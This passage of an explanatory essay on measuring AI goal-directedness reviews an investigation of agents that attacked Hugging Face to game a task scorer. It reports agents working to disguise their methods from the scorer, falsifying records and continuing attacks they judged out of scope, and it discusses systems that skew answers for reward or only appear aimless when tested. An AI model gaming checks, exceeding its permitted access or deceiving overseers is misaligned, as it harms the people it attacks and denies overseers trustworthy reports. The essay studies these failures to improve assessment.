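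The agents' stated reasons don't help much in deciding between these two explanations. The investigators used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By their count, 97 agents had expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts, so at least 86 had expressed both. The AI systems identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the classifications carefully.

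The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted answers. They continued because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.

The agents were wrong to believe this. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have earned full marks. An assessor who assumed that the agents knew this would find most of their work pointless. The work makes sense only if the agents were trying to get a passing score and were mistaken about how to get one. An assessor often has to infer a system's beliefs as well as its goal to explain its behaviour.

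Researchers could test this explanation by recreating the situation in a sealed simulation and telling some of the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents' goal is a passing score, most of those told this should submit their answers and stop. Wijk and colleagues could not try this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

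#### Their own score or the group's

It is less clear whether each agent was pursuing its own score or the group's success. Agents shared most discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and often wrote that they wanted to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances.

However, many of the agents that made these sacrifices had little to lose. Some were near the end of their computing budget, and others believed the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent with a large budget left reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero, so giving them up was rational. An agent that cared mostly about its own score and only slightly about the others could have made the same sacrifice.

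The case of an agent that still expected to pass is more revealing. It had prepared an experiment that would have given the group information about the scorer, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work. It judged that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result, for little benefit. This suggests that the agent put its own score ahead of helping the group, but it is only one agent. Training may also explain some of the agents' cooperation, since one researcher told the investigators that the training had included working with other agents in certain cases.

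#### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew their behaviour was unintended. In the 10 to 30 transcripts they checked for this, they saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Ethical concerns occasionally limited what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative.

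The investigators were less sure about concealment. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely about hiding from people. This is more consistent with a desire to pass the test than with a long-term plan to escape human control. But agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications found were all small and obvious experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

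Another problem was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the copies lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They describe their answers as preliminary and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

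They also did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Shortly before their work began, METR had urged AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine the most serious ones. As The Decoder reported, METR wanted these investigations to establish the agents' "motives" and how those motives arose.

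### Systems without goals

Some researchers want to avoid the problem by building systems that have no goals. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system could help with research, or act as a safeguard by estimating how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm.

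The safety of this design depends on the system having no goals, which someone would have to check. A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. If it had a goal, it could skew the probabilities it reports to achieve that goal.

An assessor could test a system by changing what an answer leads to without changing the question. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The assessor asks again, but adds that if the answer is above 40%, the system will receive more computing power. This doesn't affect the weather, so the answer should stay the same. If it rises to 45%, and this keeps happening with other questions, the system is probably using its answers to get computing power. The assessor would have to try many possible rewards, because the system might be pursuing something other than computing power.

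The assessor should also test any product built around the system. Suppose a company's program uses Scientist AI to identify which of 100 actions is most likely to increase sales, carries out that action, and repeats this every hour. Scientist AI may have no goal, but the whole program pursues sales, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

Another difficulty is that the developers of such a system would want a low score. As the invented example showed, a low score can give little reassurance if the system recognises the test. They would need evidence from inside the system as well as from its answers.

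### Training towards the score

Developers might also use a measure of goal-directedness to make their systems more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues suggest it could be a training metric, either to increase a model's autonomy or to monitor it for safety. Xu and Rivera acknowledge their work could help developers build more goal-directed models, which would increase the worst risks, but they think the benefits of understanding goal-directedness outweigh this danger.

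Developers are tempted to reward persistence because customers don't want an agent that gives up early or leaves half its ability unused. But the Hugging Face agents show what persistence can lead to when a task is impossible. A developer who rewards persistence should also include tasks where the right response is to stop and report the problem.

Training towards a score can also make the score less informative. For instance, training could raise GD by making the model do worse on the ability tests without improving its performance on the task. Similarly, a developer who trained for a low score to make a system look safe might end up with one that only appears aimless during tests.

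Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some measurements out of training. OpenAI tries to do this with its models' written reasoning. The Hugging Face agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's policy may be one reason. If so, the investigators learned as much as they did from the agents' reasoning partly because training had given the agents little reason to hide it.
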